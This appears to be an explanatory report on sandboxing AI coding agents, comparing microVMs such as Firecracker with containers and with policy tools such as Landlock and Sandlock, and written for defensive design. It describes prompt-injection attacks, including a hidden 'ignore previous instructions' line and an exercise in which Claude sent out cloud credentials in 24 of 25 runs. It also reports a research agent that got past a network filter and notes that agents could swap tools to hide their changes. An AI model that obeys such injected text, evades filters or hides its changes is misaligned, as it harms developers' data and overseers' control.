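# MicroVM sandboxes for AI agents: separate kernels, access policies held outside the agent, and whether an agent can change its own permissions

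## Why agents are given sandboxes, and what it means to assume the agent is hostile

An AI agent is a language model plus the program that lets it run commands, use tools and act over many steps. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent can affect. In a microVM sandbox, each agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, while software outside that machine holds the rules on which files, network addresses and credentials the agent may use. Cloud companies already used microVMs to run untrusted code. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that Amazon Web Services uses one, Firecracker, for its Lambda service, and several firms that rent out agent sandboxes do the same. An agent is in one respect a harder case than most customers' code, because it writes its programs as it goes, partly based on text that strangers supplied.

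### A small coding job

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, install a package the fix depends on, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, starts from nearly the same job and observes that everything the agent needs for it can also be used to do harm.

The agent needs a network connection to download the package and to call its model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. Data can leave over the same connection, and a developer's machine often holds credentials as well as code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists files of access tokens in the project folder and the SSH keys that open other machines. An outbound connection can also let an attacker in through a "reverse shell", in which the compromised machine connects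 to the attacker, who sends commands back over that connection. Restricting the agent to a few approved addresses gives only limited protection. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) notes that an attacker's service can share an internet address with the legitimate one, so a rule based only on addresses lets both through.

The agent also needs a key for the model and usually a token for the site that hosts the code, such as GitHub. If the agent can read these credentials, it can send them anywhere it can reach over the network, and a token that can open a pull request can often do much more.

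The agent also has to hand back files, and some files run without anyone deciding to run them. Docker, the container company, warns users of its agent sandbox about Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs on events such as a commit. Hooks do not appear in the usual listing of changes, so a developer who reviews the agent's work line by line can still miss one. Ghosh adds the workflow files that a build server runs at the next upload. In these cases the agent stays inside its sandbox and writes a file that somebody else runs outside it.

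Many developers handle all this by running the agent with their own permissions and approving its actions one at a time. NVIDIA's security team warns that people get used to the prompts and start approving without reading. Sandboxes are the obvious alternative, but in an informal poll by Prasakis, 26 of 68 users of coding agents currently ran their agents in one and 35 never had. He recruited through his professional network and a Georgia Tech course, and a third of the respondents work in security, so the share of all developers who use sandboxes may well be lower.

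### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and processes (running programs), and ordinary programs cannot access any of these directly. When the agent's test reads a file or its package installer opens a connection, it does so through a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Sandboxes rely on this for much of their control, since a program whose system calls fail can do very little. However, a bug in the kernel's handling of one system call can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

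A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the machine, with its own file tree and process list, for example. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug in one container, as Ghosh puts it, is a bug in all of them. Fedora Magazine, which covers the Fedora version of Linux, concludes that containers are not enough as a security boundary for coding agents, because recent kernel bugs let an ordinary user become administrator.

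A virtual machine has its own kernel, and features of the processor keep it apart from the real computer it runs on, which is called the host. The guest is everything inside the virtual machine, which here includes the agent, its tools and the guest kernel. Host software called the hypervisor uses those processor features to keep guests apart. Another piece of host software, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), creates the virtual machine and provides its virtual devices, such as a disk. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few devices, and it starts in a fraction of a second.

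With this arrangement the agent can have administrator rights on its own machine but not on anyone else's. Docker's product gives the agent full control inside the guest so that it can install whatever the job requires. But the agent could not complete the job if the guest had no channel to the outside. The package has to come in, the token has to reach GitHub and the files have to get back, and the host has to provide an opening for each.

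### Prompt injection

Other people write much of the text that an agent reads, including the project's README, the bug report, the package's documentation and the web page with the suggested fix. Prompt injection means putting instructions in such text so that the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate uses a hidden line in a CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so. In the coding job, an attacker might use a hidden line in a bug report to tell the agent to include the contents of a key file in its pull request.

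The name comes from an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a fragment of the query language SQL into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models don't allow the same separation. A model receives a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can label the data, train the model to take the labels into account, or filter out known attack phrases, but an attacker can always rephrase. He concludes that there may never be a complete fix, and that builders should limit what a model can do when it mistakes data for instructions.

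*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts on 13 models. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file, and had to use it to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of that action. In one kind of scenario, the goal was to make a coding agent plant a backdoor when it had been asked to fix a bug. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Some attacks worked on every model, with success rates from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

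These figures are for 2025 models, most of them run with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the contest favored the attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Even a success rate of half a percent is a poor basis for security when an attacker can plant the same text in thousands of projects.

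### The agent as adversary

An attacker is only one possible cause of harm. A model can hallucinate a package name, leading the developer's machine to install malware that somebody registered under that name. It can also delete the wrong directory or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Ghosh cites OpenAI's September 2026 report on a research agent that got past a network filter to reach an outside chatbot, with no attacker involved. These cases look much alike from outside the guest. A process tries to open a connection or write a file that it shouldn't, and the host has to allow or refuse the request without knowing the reason for it.

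Most of the designs here therefore assume that the agent is hostile. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, and calls the reason for its hostility immaterial. This is a design rule and doesn't imply that agents usually mean harm. A sandbox that holds against a deliberate and competent opponent will also hold against the same actions when they result from a mistake.

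*Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a paper on confining coding agents, assumes an adversary that controls the model, the program around it and all the code it runs, and also knows the access policy (the rules on what the agent may use). In *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), the adversary also controls the guest's kernel, so any safety check that runs inside the guest is worthless as evidence. For example, the agents in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, have administrator rights in their sandbox, so they could replace the standard tools for listing and inspecting files with versions that hide what they changed. Computing a fingerprint of each tool inside the sandbox would not reliably detect this, because the agents could also replace the tools that compute the fingerprints. The training system instead has a server outside the sandbox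 compare a listing of the files with a baseline from before the agents started.

The alternative is to rely on training that makes the agent refuse harmful requests, instructions that forbid it to share secrets, or a detector that looks for injected text. Abdollahi and colleagues grant that such measures reduce the risk, but object that none of them gives a deterministic guarantee, one that holds every time and for every wording. Instructions in the prompt are part of the same stream of text as the attack, and a successful injection changes the model's output, including its refusals. By contrast, a host program that has no route to a given site refuses the connection regardless of what the bug report said.

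That argument shows that training is insufficient, but training can still be important. The difference between 0.5 and 8.5 percent in the competition is seventeenfold, and it matters most for actions that the rules permit, because a sandbox won't block them.

Papers also differ in what they distrust. Wang and Zheng distrust the commands and scripts that the agent runs but trust the host's kernel and the program around the model. Because that program tracks which step of the job comes next, it can tighten the rules as the work proceeds, for example by removing network access once the package is installed and the tests begin. *Names Are Not Objects* assumes that an attacker may control that program too. Some other component then has to set the rules, usually with less information about the job.

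### Towards the host and towards the network

Prasakis divides the edge of the sandbox into two boundaries. The "south" boundary, or host boundary, covers everything that passes between the sandbox and the host. It protects the developer's machine from malware and file loss, and the danger runs one way, from the sandbox to the host. The "north" boundary, or network boundary, covers traffic with every other machine, on the local network or the internet. Here the danger runs in both directions, because outsiders could steal data from the sandbox and the agent could use the sandbox as a base for attacks on other people. The boundary protects against both.

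In the coding job, the package download and the pull request cross the network boundary, and the edited files cross the host boundary. The token involves both because the host stores it and a remote site accepts it. A separate kernel mainly protects the host boundary. It helps keep the agent away from the developer's other files, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending private code to a site it is allowed to contact.

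SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, is uneven in this respect, as Prasakis acknowledges. It shares the current project folder with the guest, so the agent can read, edit or destroy anything in it. It has a switch that blocks all outside network traffic except calls to the model, but no list of other permitted sites. The agent in the example could therefore install the package only with the switch off, when it could also send the project anywhere.

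### Getting out, changing the rules, and acting within them

Whether a sandbox is safe depends on three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the agent can escape, meaning gain control of something outside the sandbox, for instance by exploiting a bug in the VMM. The second is whether it can change the rules, for instance by editing the file that lists the permitted sites. The third is what it can do within the rules, using the network, token and files that the job requires.

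A good answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. An agent that can edit its own list of permitted sites doesn't need a kernel bug to reach a blocked one. Even if the virtual machine has no flaws and the agent cannot change its rules, the agent can still paste private code into a public pull request.

Careful threat models keep these questions separate. *Names Are Not Objects* excludes escapes through the kernel, and also excludes an agent encoding data it is allowed to read in traffic to a site it is allowed to contact. Ghosh controls whom the agent contacts but not what it sends them. Abdollahi and colleagues defend against far more than either, but exclude the misuse of authorised remote services. The research literature separates the questions less consistently. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field,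 counts five papers on isolation, but one of them describes a filter on a browsing agent's web requests, which is closer to a rule about permitted actions than to isolation.

Builders of sandboxes give these questions different weights, and their designs fall into roughly four overlapping positions. Some rely mainly on a separate kernel. They let the agent act freely inside a microVM, whose boundary Docker describes as its primary trust boundary. Others, such as Wang and Zheng, put policy first. They use the host's kernel and a small supervisor (a program that checks the agent's requests) to enforce narrow rules on each command, which avoids the overhead of a virtual machine. Ghosh combines a microVM with policy enforced on the host. The microVM has no network card, and anything leaving it must go through a host program that can refuse the request. Abdollahi and colleagues distrust the host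 as well, so they put the supervisor in a separate virtual machine whose memory the processor protects even from the host's software.

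## The case for a separate kernel for each agent

Some builders rely mainly on a separate kernel for each agent because containers share one. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting microVMs faster, points out that one bug in a shared kernel can expose every customer on the machine. Linux offers programs more than 300 system calls. An operator can block some of them with a filter, but a coding agent runs compilers, package installers and test suites, which together use a large number of them. A filter strict enough to keep the agent away from most kernel bugs would probably also stop it from doing its work.

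Amazon Web Services (AWS), Docker and smaller firms such as E2B and Edera therefore give each agent its own kernel. An agent in a container shares a kernel with everyone else on the machine. If it uses a kernel bug to take full control of that kernel, it can read their files and switch off any rules the kernel enforces. An agent that does the same in a microVM controls only its own kernel. To get any further, it needs another bug in different software, where it has far fewer places to look for one.

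Unlike a container, a microVM keeps the kernel that the agent calls out of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The operator can let the agent load its own code into the guest kernel, because nobody else's safety depends on that kernel.

The host's kernel stays in the trusted computing base, though. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, an article from a firm that sells microVM hosting, compares six ways of separating tenants and lists what tenants share in each. Tenants in microVMs still share the host's operating system, the VMM, the hypervisor and the hardware, but they lose direct access to the shared kernel. Trickest's *Why We Built a Slower Sandbox*, also by a vendor, makes the suitably modest claim that taking over one guest must not give the agent access to another sandbox on the same operating system.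 It doesn't claim that an agent can never escape.

The argument also applies to a developer's laptop that runs one agent and has no other tenants. There, a separate kernel helps protect the developer's own files and credentials rather than other customers.

### One file write in a container and in a microVM

In the example job, the agent fixes the failing test by changing a line in a source file. Its editing tool makes a "write" system call, which passes the kernel an open file, the new text and its length.

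In a container, this call goes directly to the host's kernel. The kernel checks that the program opened the file for writing, finds the file in the layered file system that most containers use, copies the text into its own memory and later has a driver write it to the physical disk. The agent chooses every argument of the call, and the code that processes those arguments has full control of the machine. If that code fails to check a length properly, the agent may be able to overwrite kernel memory.

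In a microVM, the same call goes to the guest kernel, which does the same checks and copies the text into the guest's memory. The host has no part in this. It becomes involved only when the guest kernel saves the text to its disk. That disk is virtual, and often it is just one large file on the host. The save then takes five steps:

1. The guest kernel's disk driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory. The request gives the operation, the position on the disk, the address of the data and its length.
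2. The driver notifies the virtual disk by writing to a special address. This makes the processor leave the guest and run the hypervisor, which alerts the VMM.
3. The VMM reads the request and checks that the data lies within the guest's memory and the position within the disk.
4. The VMM makes its own system call to write the data to the disk file, and the host's kernel carries it out.
5. The VMM marks the request as finished and sends the guest a virtual interrupt, after which the guest kernel can reuse the memory.

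With either a container or a microVM, the host's kernel writes the agent's text to a real disk. In the container the agent makes the system call itself, while in the microVM a small host program makes it, with arguments it has checked. An agent that controls the guest kernel can put anything in the queue, so the checks in step 3 have to withstand deliberately malformed requests.

The request in the queue contains a position on a disk but no file name, so the VMM can't distinguish a change to a test from a change to a Git hook. An operator who wants rules about particular files has to enforce them outside the VMM.

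With a shared folder, the guest's requests refer to files and directories instead of numbered disk blocks, and a host program performs the operations on the host's own files. Microsoft offers sandboxes based on Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside microVMs, and its documentation lists virtiofsd as the host program that shares files with each virtual machine. Developers like shared folders because they can watch the agent's edits appear. However, file sharing gives the agent a more complex interface to attack than a virtual disk does, and any malicious Git hook the agent writes appears directly in the developer's project.

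### How the processor confines a kernel

A kernel normally has complete control of a computer, so running one safely as a guest takes special hardware, which processors provide as a guest mode. Guest mode keeps the usual division between kernel and programs, and an ordinary Linux kernel runs in it with little or no change. The guest's programs make system calls to the guest kernel at close to full speed.

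Some operations, however, cause an exit. The processor suspends the guest, saves its state and switches to the hypervisor, which looks up the reason for the exit. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. KVM handles many exits itself and passes others, such as a request to a virtual device, to the VMM. Then the guest resumes where it stopped. Each exit takes time, so a virtual machine slows pure computation only slightly but has a larger effect on programs that often use virtual devices.

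A second mechanism isolates memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using a page table that the kernel maintains. If a guest kernel could fill in its page table with real physical addresses, it could read all of the machine's memory. The processor therefore translates every guest address twice. The guest's table turns a virtual address into a "guest physical" address, which the guest kernel treats as real memory. The host's table then turns that address into a host physical address, the actual location in the computer's memory chips.

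If G is the guest's table and H is the host's, a program that uses the virtual address *v* reaches the memory at H(G(*v*)). An agent with root (administrator) rights in the guest can change G however it likes, but every result still goes through H, so the agent can reach only memory for which H has an entry.

The agent also can't edit H. The hypervisor stores H in host memory and puts no entry in H that points to that memory, so no guest address leads there. The processor finds H through a setting that only software outside guest mode can change, and a guest that tries to change it causes an exit. Root access in the guest doesn't help, because it only gives control over the guest's kernel and the guest's table. All this assumes that the hypervisor fills in H correctly and that the processor works as specified.

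The double translation slows memory access when the processor has to look up an address from scratch. Page tables commonly have four levels, and an ordinary lookup reads one entry at each. In a virtual machine, each guest entry is stored at a guest physical address, so the processor needs four reads of the host's table to find the entry and one more to read it. That makes 20 reads for the four levels. Translating the final guest physical address takes another four, for a total of 24. Processors avoid most of this work by caching recent translations. Hosts can also manage memory in pages of 2 MB instead of the usual 4 KB, which removes one level from the host's table and cuts the worst case to 19 reads.

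### Firecracker

AWS built Firecracker for its Lambda service, which runs short programs for a very large number of customers. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the host. This process is the VMM, so it sets up the guest's memory and provides its virtual devices, while KVM operates the processor's guest mode.

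General-purpose VMMs such as QEMU emulate decades of PC hardware. Each virtual device is code that interprets input from the guest, so leaving one out removes a possible source of bugs. A device can be dangerous even when nobody uses it. In 2015, researchers found that a guest could attack QEMU through its virtual floppy-disk controller. The 2020 version of Firecracker offered only a network card, a disk, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller, which the guest used to reset the machine. The developers have since added a few more devices, but the list is still short.

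One of the available devices is vsock, a socket channel between guest and host that needs no network card. Firecracker connects it to a local socket on the host, where a program can listen. An operator can therefore leave out the network card and let the guest communicate only with that program.

The designers also planned for a guest that takes over the Firecracker process. A separate program called the jailer starts Firecracker in a small directory tree, with a restricted view of the machine, limited resources and no administrator rights. Firecracker then applies a system-call filter to itself. The filter described in the 2020 paper permitted 24 system calls and restricted their arguments. An attacker who controls the process can't use it to start another program, for example, because the filter blocks the necessary call.

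These are largely the techniques that containers use. They work better here because Firecracker does one job, so its developers can list in advance every system call it needs, which nobody can do for a coding agent. But the system call filter has to permit calls to KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, so it gives little protection against a bug in KVM.

### Start-up time and snapshots

Oxide (2026), which sells computers for private clouds and recommends virtual machines for agents, concedes that ordinary virtual machines take seconds to start and occupy gigabytes, while containers start in milliseconds and occupy megabytes.

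Firecracker reduced both startup time and memory overhead. In the 2020 paper, a microVM with a minimal Linux kernel began running the customer's program in under 125 milliseconds, and one host could create up to 150 microVMs per second. The memory overhead was under 5 MB per microVM, not counting the memory the guest itself used. Some microVM systems use more memory. SoftwareSeni's *AI Agent Sandboxing Explained* warns that operators who run Kata Containers at scale have to plan for the memory each sandbox uses.

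Booting is only part of the delay, since the agent's tools and libraries also have to load. Some container platforms avoid this by "forking" a process that has already loaded everything, so that the copy shares the original's memory until either one changes it. *Aquifer* explains that this doesn't work for microVMs because the host has to create new virtual processors, virtual devices and an address space for each one, and two microVMs can't share these. Platforms use snapshots instead. The VMM pauses a microVM that is ready for work and saves its memory, processor state and device state to files. To start another, the host creates its processors, devices and address space, loads the saved state and continues from the same point. The host can load most of the memory later, as the guest uses each page.

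Snapshots create a security risk that operators can easily overlook. Every virtual machine started from the same snapshot begins with the same memory, including the state of its random-number generator, so two agents could produce the same secret key unless the guest refreshes that state. Each copy also contains any password that was in memory when the snapshot was taken, so it is safer to take the snapshot before the guest receives any credentials.

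Vendors now quote much shorter start-up times than in 2020, or at least say the delay is too short to notice. Vercel, whose agent sandbox runs on Firecracker, says that agents need thousands of sandboxes for one task, each starting in less than a second. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* gives a start-up time of under a second from a snapshot. In *The Ten-Millisecond Agent*, Huici, who runs Unikraft, claims about 10 milliseconds for its platform. Vendors may measure start-up time differently, so these numbers can't be used to rank them. The differences probably matter little for an agent that spends minutes on a task and seconds waiting for each reply from the model, unless it creates thousands of sandboxes.

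### The memory of an idle agent

Memory use is harder to reduce. Unique's *Agent Sandboxes*, a vendor's planning guide for agents on Kata Containers, tells customers to plan for 4 GiB per sandbox and calls memory the limiting resource. It also recommends keeping one idle sandbox ready for every two active users. A company with 100 simultaneous users would therefore need 150 sandboxes and 600 GiB of memory, so the VMM's own few megabytes add little to the total.

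Much of that memory is unused at any given moment. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) attributes the waste to the way agents alternate between waiting for the model and running tools. While the program around the model, which the paper calls the harness, waits for a response, the microVM is almost idle. When the model then asks for a tool, such as a test run, memory use jumps by an unpredictable amount. After the tool finishes, the guest kernel has free memory again, but the host often keeps physical memory reserved for the earlier peak.

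The host has two usual ways to take memory back from a guest, and neither suits an agent. The first is swapping, which moves pages that the guest hasn't used recently to disk. The harness will need its memory again when the model replies, but until then that memory looks as inactive as the data left behind by a finished tool. Swapping treats both the same, so the host wastes time saving data that no program will read again. The second is a "balloon", a driver that claims memory inside the guest so that the host can use it elsewhere. A guest shrunk to fit a waiting harness may be too small for the next tool, which then stalls or fails.

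The guest kernel makes the problem worse by mixing the harness's memory and the tools' memory within the same 2 MB pages. To recover the part of such a page that is no longer in use, the host has to split the page into 4 KB pages, and the harness then loses the shorter address lookup.

Wu and colleagues observe that the harness already has the information the host is trying to guess. It starts each wait and each tool, and gets the result when the tool ends. Tide, their modification of Linux and Firecracker, uses this information in three ways:

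- **Separate regions.** The harness gets its own region of guest memory, called an arena, and so does each substantial tool run. Arenas consist of whole 2 MB pages, so the host can release one without splitting pages that another uses.
- **Moving the harness to disk.** A small program called Anchor, outside these arenas, forwards requests to the model and launches the tools. If the model takes longer than a short grace period, Anchor suspends the harness and asks the host to move its arena to disk. It asks for the arena back when the model finishes reasoning and is about to reply.
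- **Discarding finished tools.** When a tool exits, Anchor keeps its output and has the host throw away the rest of its arena.

The guest reports the relevant ranges of guest physical addresses, and the hypervisor finds the corresponding host memory in its own table.

Wu and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs on six tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three coding agents. They added up the host memory in use over the whole of each run:

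| Coding agent | Memory saved against ordinary Firecracker | Memory saved against HyperAlloc | Extra running time against ordinary Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 46.8% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 39.3% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 32.9% | 1.9% |

HyperAlloc is an earlier system that lets the hypervisor reclaim memory the guest has freed. It made almost no difference here, because these tools used little memory and most of the savings came from moving the idle harness to disk. In a separate test on eight office and data-processing tasks, the six that took more than a second ran within 1.7 percent of their normal time.

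The savings are large enough to matter to a company that hosts thousands of agents, but the evidence comes from only one server and one recorded run per task and agent. HyperAlloc also ran on QEMU, while the other two ran on Firecracker. The percentages exclude memory already in use when each run began, so a microVM's total memory use falls by a smaller percentage than the table shows.

Tide also shows how efficiency and isolation can conflict. It adds a channel from guest to host, and a hostile guest could send false reports through it. Because the hypervisor looks up the ranges in its own table for that guest, a false report should damage only the guest's own memory. This protection depends on the new code being correct, and the experiments tested the code's speed and memory use rather than its security.

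### Two services from AWS

Platforms already run agents in microVMs on a large scale. Wu and colleagues call microVMs the sandbox of choice on agent platforms and give E2B and AWS's AgentCore as examples. Docker also uses them for agents it hosts in its cloud, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

AWS (2026) announced Lambda MicroVMs on June 22. The service runs code written by users or by AI in a separate Firecracker microVM for each user or job. The customer describes the environment in a Dockerfile, the file normally used to define a container, and AWS builds a microVM image from it. Each microVM has its own web address, and the customer can suspend it and resume it later with its state intact, for up to eight hours. AWS says that developers previously had to choose between strong isolation, fast starts and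 keeping state, and that the new service removes this trade-off. That is a sales claim, but Firecracker itself is heavily used. AWS says it handles more than 15 trillion Lambda function calls a month.

The pricing fits the uneven demand that Wu and colleagues describe. AWS charges for a baseline while the microVM runs, and lets the microVM grow to four times that baseline at busy moments for an extra charge.

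AWS's guide to using the service with Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents describes a setup in which Anthropic hosts the model and the harness (the program that directs the agent), and the microVM runs only the tool calls. In Tide, the harness runs inside the guest. Keeping it outside improves security because malicious code that takes over the guest can't rewrite the harness, and the key for the model never has to enter the guest. Prompt injection remains possible because the model still reads results from the guest.

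Some agents need sessions longer than eight hours. In *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, Tarre (2026) reports on an AWS alternative to the AgentCore microVMs that keeps sessions for up to 14 days. This alternative also puts several agents in one runtime with shared sessions, so customers who choose it for the longer sessions may give up some separation between agents.

Nitro Sandboxes bring a similar boundary to customers who run containers on AWS's rented virtual machines. They used to have difficulty adding microVMs, because a microVM would have had to run inside another virtual machine, and AWS's standard machines didn't support this nesting. In an earlier guide to Kata Containers, AWS told customers to rent entire physical servers instead. In February 2026, it began to allow nesting on three families of machines, as reported in Techzine's *AWS breidt EC2 uit met ondersteuning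 voor geneste virtualisatie*.

Nitro Sandboxes, launched in November 2026, avoid nesting. AWS says they give each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine at nearly bare-hardware speed. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that the customer's rented machine supplies the sandbox's processors and memory, but the sandbox runs beside that machine instead of inside it. Nitro, AWS's own hypervisor, separates the two. An agent that takes over its guest kernel therefore faces Nitro, which AWS has deliberately kept very small, with no customer-run hypervisor in between.

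For a customer who already uses Kubernetes, the common system for managing containers, the change takes one line of configuration, and AWS doesn't charge extra for it. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists three practical limits: no direct access to graphics processors, at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the computing power on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. InfoQ also calls the sandboxes Firecracker microVMs, although AWS's summary mentions only the Nitro System. Vaughan-Nichols concludes that customers can trust Nitro because it has been in production for nearly ten years. That record is good evidence for the hypervisor, but weaker evidence for the new software that creates and manages sandboxes.

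### What a separate kernel leaves open

None of these mechanisms determines which network connections and credentials the guest receives. A Lambda microVM can connect to the public internet or to the customer's private network, and the customer decides what the agent can reach. In *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, Cross (2026) is inconsistent on this point, first saying that the vsock link between a Nitro sandbox and its parent machine removes the external network path, then warning that isolation doesn't stop an agent from making unauthorized outbound calls and that customers still need network rules. Customers should follow the warning, because a private channel to the parent machine doesn't restrict the agent if software there forwards whatever the agent sends.

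Trickest likewise treats credentials and network access as separate responsibilities, which can cause incidents even when the virtual machine's isolation is intact. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) similarly says that isolation does not affect how an agent uses a tool once the tool is inside the sandbox.

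## The case for putting policy before isolation

A microVM with no security flaws can still contain a working GitHub token and an open network connection. The agent inside can use the token to change code that nobody asked it to touch, or send the whole project to an outsider. Some builders conclude that an agent's permissions matter more than its kernel. They would first write narrow rules on files, network addresses and credentials, then decide how much isolation to add.

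*Why your microVM sandbox solves a particular problem very well*, an essay by decodebytes, argues for putting policy before isolation. It ends by promoting nono, an open-source tool for enforcing access policies. A microVM is meant to stop hostile code from breaking out and harming the host. But a coding agent usually works with its user's own access. Pushing a branch with Git, for example, often requires an SSH key. If the developer copies that key into the guest, a package's install script can read it and send it away without escaping the microVM, so the hypervisor won't intervene. The hypervisor also can't apply a rule such as "read the source folder but not the secrets folder", because it doesn't see file names.

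In an exercise described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A separate kernel would not have stopped the theft if the virtual machine had contained the file and an open network connection, but a rule against reading the file or contacting the address would have.

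Even some companies that sell isolation agree that it isn't enough. NanoVMs' *The Shell is Not a Sandbox* (2026) argues that running a program in Firecracker and calling that a sandbox makes it no safer than running it on an ordinary rented server. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) compares 14 sandboxes for coding agents and concludes that isolation protects the host from code in the sandbox, but doesn't protect the sandbox's own contents from that code.

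However, the argument is partly about careless use of microVMs. A guest can access only the folders its operator shares, so a developer who shares just the project keeps the agent away from the SSH keys in the home directory. decodebytes also recommends giving the agent a stand-in token and substituting the real one outside its process, which works just as well with a microVM. The argument is stronger for things the agent needs, such as the project's own files and a connection to the package registry.

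### Landlock and system-call filters

The lighter tools run the agent's commands directly on the host's kernel and have that kernel enforce the rules. On Linux, one way to do this is Landlock, which lets an ordinary program restrict itself without administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's own documentation, describes the procedure:

1. The program creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of action it covers, such as reading files, writing files or opening connections. The kernel will deny all of these unless a rule allows them.
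2. It adds rules, for example one that permits reading and running anything under the system's program folder.
3. It gives up the ability to gain extra privileges, so that it can't get around the rules by launching a program with administrator rights.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself.

From then on, the kernel checks every covered action, including those of any process the program starts later. Nothing can remove the ruleset from a running process. The process can add more rulesets, up to a total of 16, but an action succeeds only if all of them allow it. In the coding job, the program around the model could start the test suite under a ruleset that lets it write only in the project folder and read only that folder and the system libraries. The tests would still run as the developer, but they couldn't open the developer's SSH key.

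Landlock's network rules are much coarser, because they specify ports rather than sites. A rule that lets the agent reach the package registry on port 443, which secure websites use, also lets it reach almost every other website. Landlock checks permission to read or write when a program opens a file, so a file opened before the rules took effect stays usable. Older kernels support fewer kinds of rule, and Salaün advises programs to apply whatever the kernel supports. This is sensible when the goal is some extra protection, but it could leave a sandbox for hostile code weaker than its operator believes.

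A system-call filter (seccomp on Linux) is a small program that the kernel runs each time a process makes a system call. It allows or refuses the call based on the call's number and arguments. Child processes inherit the filter, and a process can add filters but not remove them. A filter can block a dangerous call, but it can't restrict which files a program opens, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name and can't read the name stored there.

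Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's tool, combines both mechanisms with a supervisor, a separate process that the agent's command doesn't control. Landlock and the filter enforce the rules that are known in advance. When a decision depends on details of a system call, such as which site a program is trying to contact, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock's code.

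Sandlock's supervisor copies the address from the program's memory once, checks the copy, and opens the connection for the program. If it only checked the address and let the call continue, the kernel would read the address from the program's memory again, and another thread of the program might have replaced it since the check.

Sandlock sends web traffic through a local proxy that reads each request, so it can distinguish between pages on one site. For encrypted traffic, the confined program has to trust a certificate that Sandlock issues. Without this, Sandlock checks only the network address and port, so it can't distinguish between sites that share an address.

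### What per-command rules add

Sandlock adds little delay. On a laptop-class machine, Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of extra start-up time per command, while starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. A database ran at normal speed. The supervisor added about 35 microseconds to the round trip of a small message, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. Sandlock also gave the correct result in ten tests of its rules, but these covered simple cases of allowed and forbidden actions, not attempts by an attacker to break the sandbox.

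Start-up time seems a weak reason to avoid microVMs, though Wang and Zheng consider it important because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. An operator can start one microVM at the beginning of a session and run every command in it. A better reason to confine each command separately is that each can have its own rules. Prompt injection is most dangerous when one process has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". Sandlock can divide a task into stages connected by pipes, which are one-way data channels, so that one stage might read private files without a network connection while another has the connection but no access to the files.

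This limits what a hijacked stage can reach, but the stage can still put a secret or a malicious instruction into the data it passes to the next one. Developers also have to work out how to divide the task so that no stage needs all three, and Sandlock can't do that for them.

### Bubblewrap, Seatbelt and gVisor

Bubblewrap is a Linux launcher that uses namespaces, the same kernel feature that gives containers their restricted view of the machine. It starts a command in a file tree that contains only selected folders, some of them read-only, and it can run the command without network access. The command can't read the SSH key because its file tree doesn't include it. Salaün warns that namespaces were "not designed for access-control" and don't allow fine-grained restrictions. Their complexity can also cause security problems, especially when untrusted programs can manipulate them.

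Seatbelt does a similar job on Apple computers. A profile lists the operations a program may perform, and the macOS kernel checks each one. The program can't drop the profile, and its child processes inherit it. Prasakis acknowledges that it is hard to say whether Seatbelt is weaker than a microVM. He considers containers weaker than microVMs, but Seatbelt enforces an explicit policy in the kernel, and the comparison depends on the type of attack.

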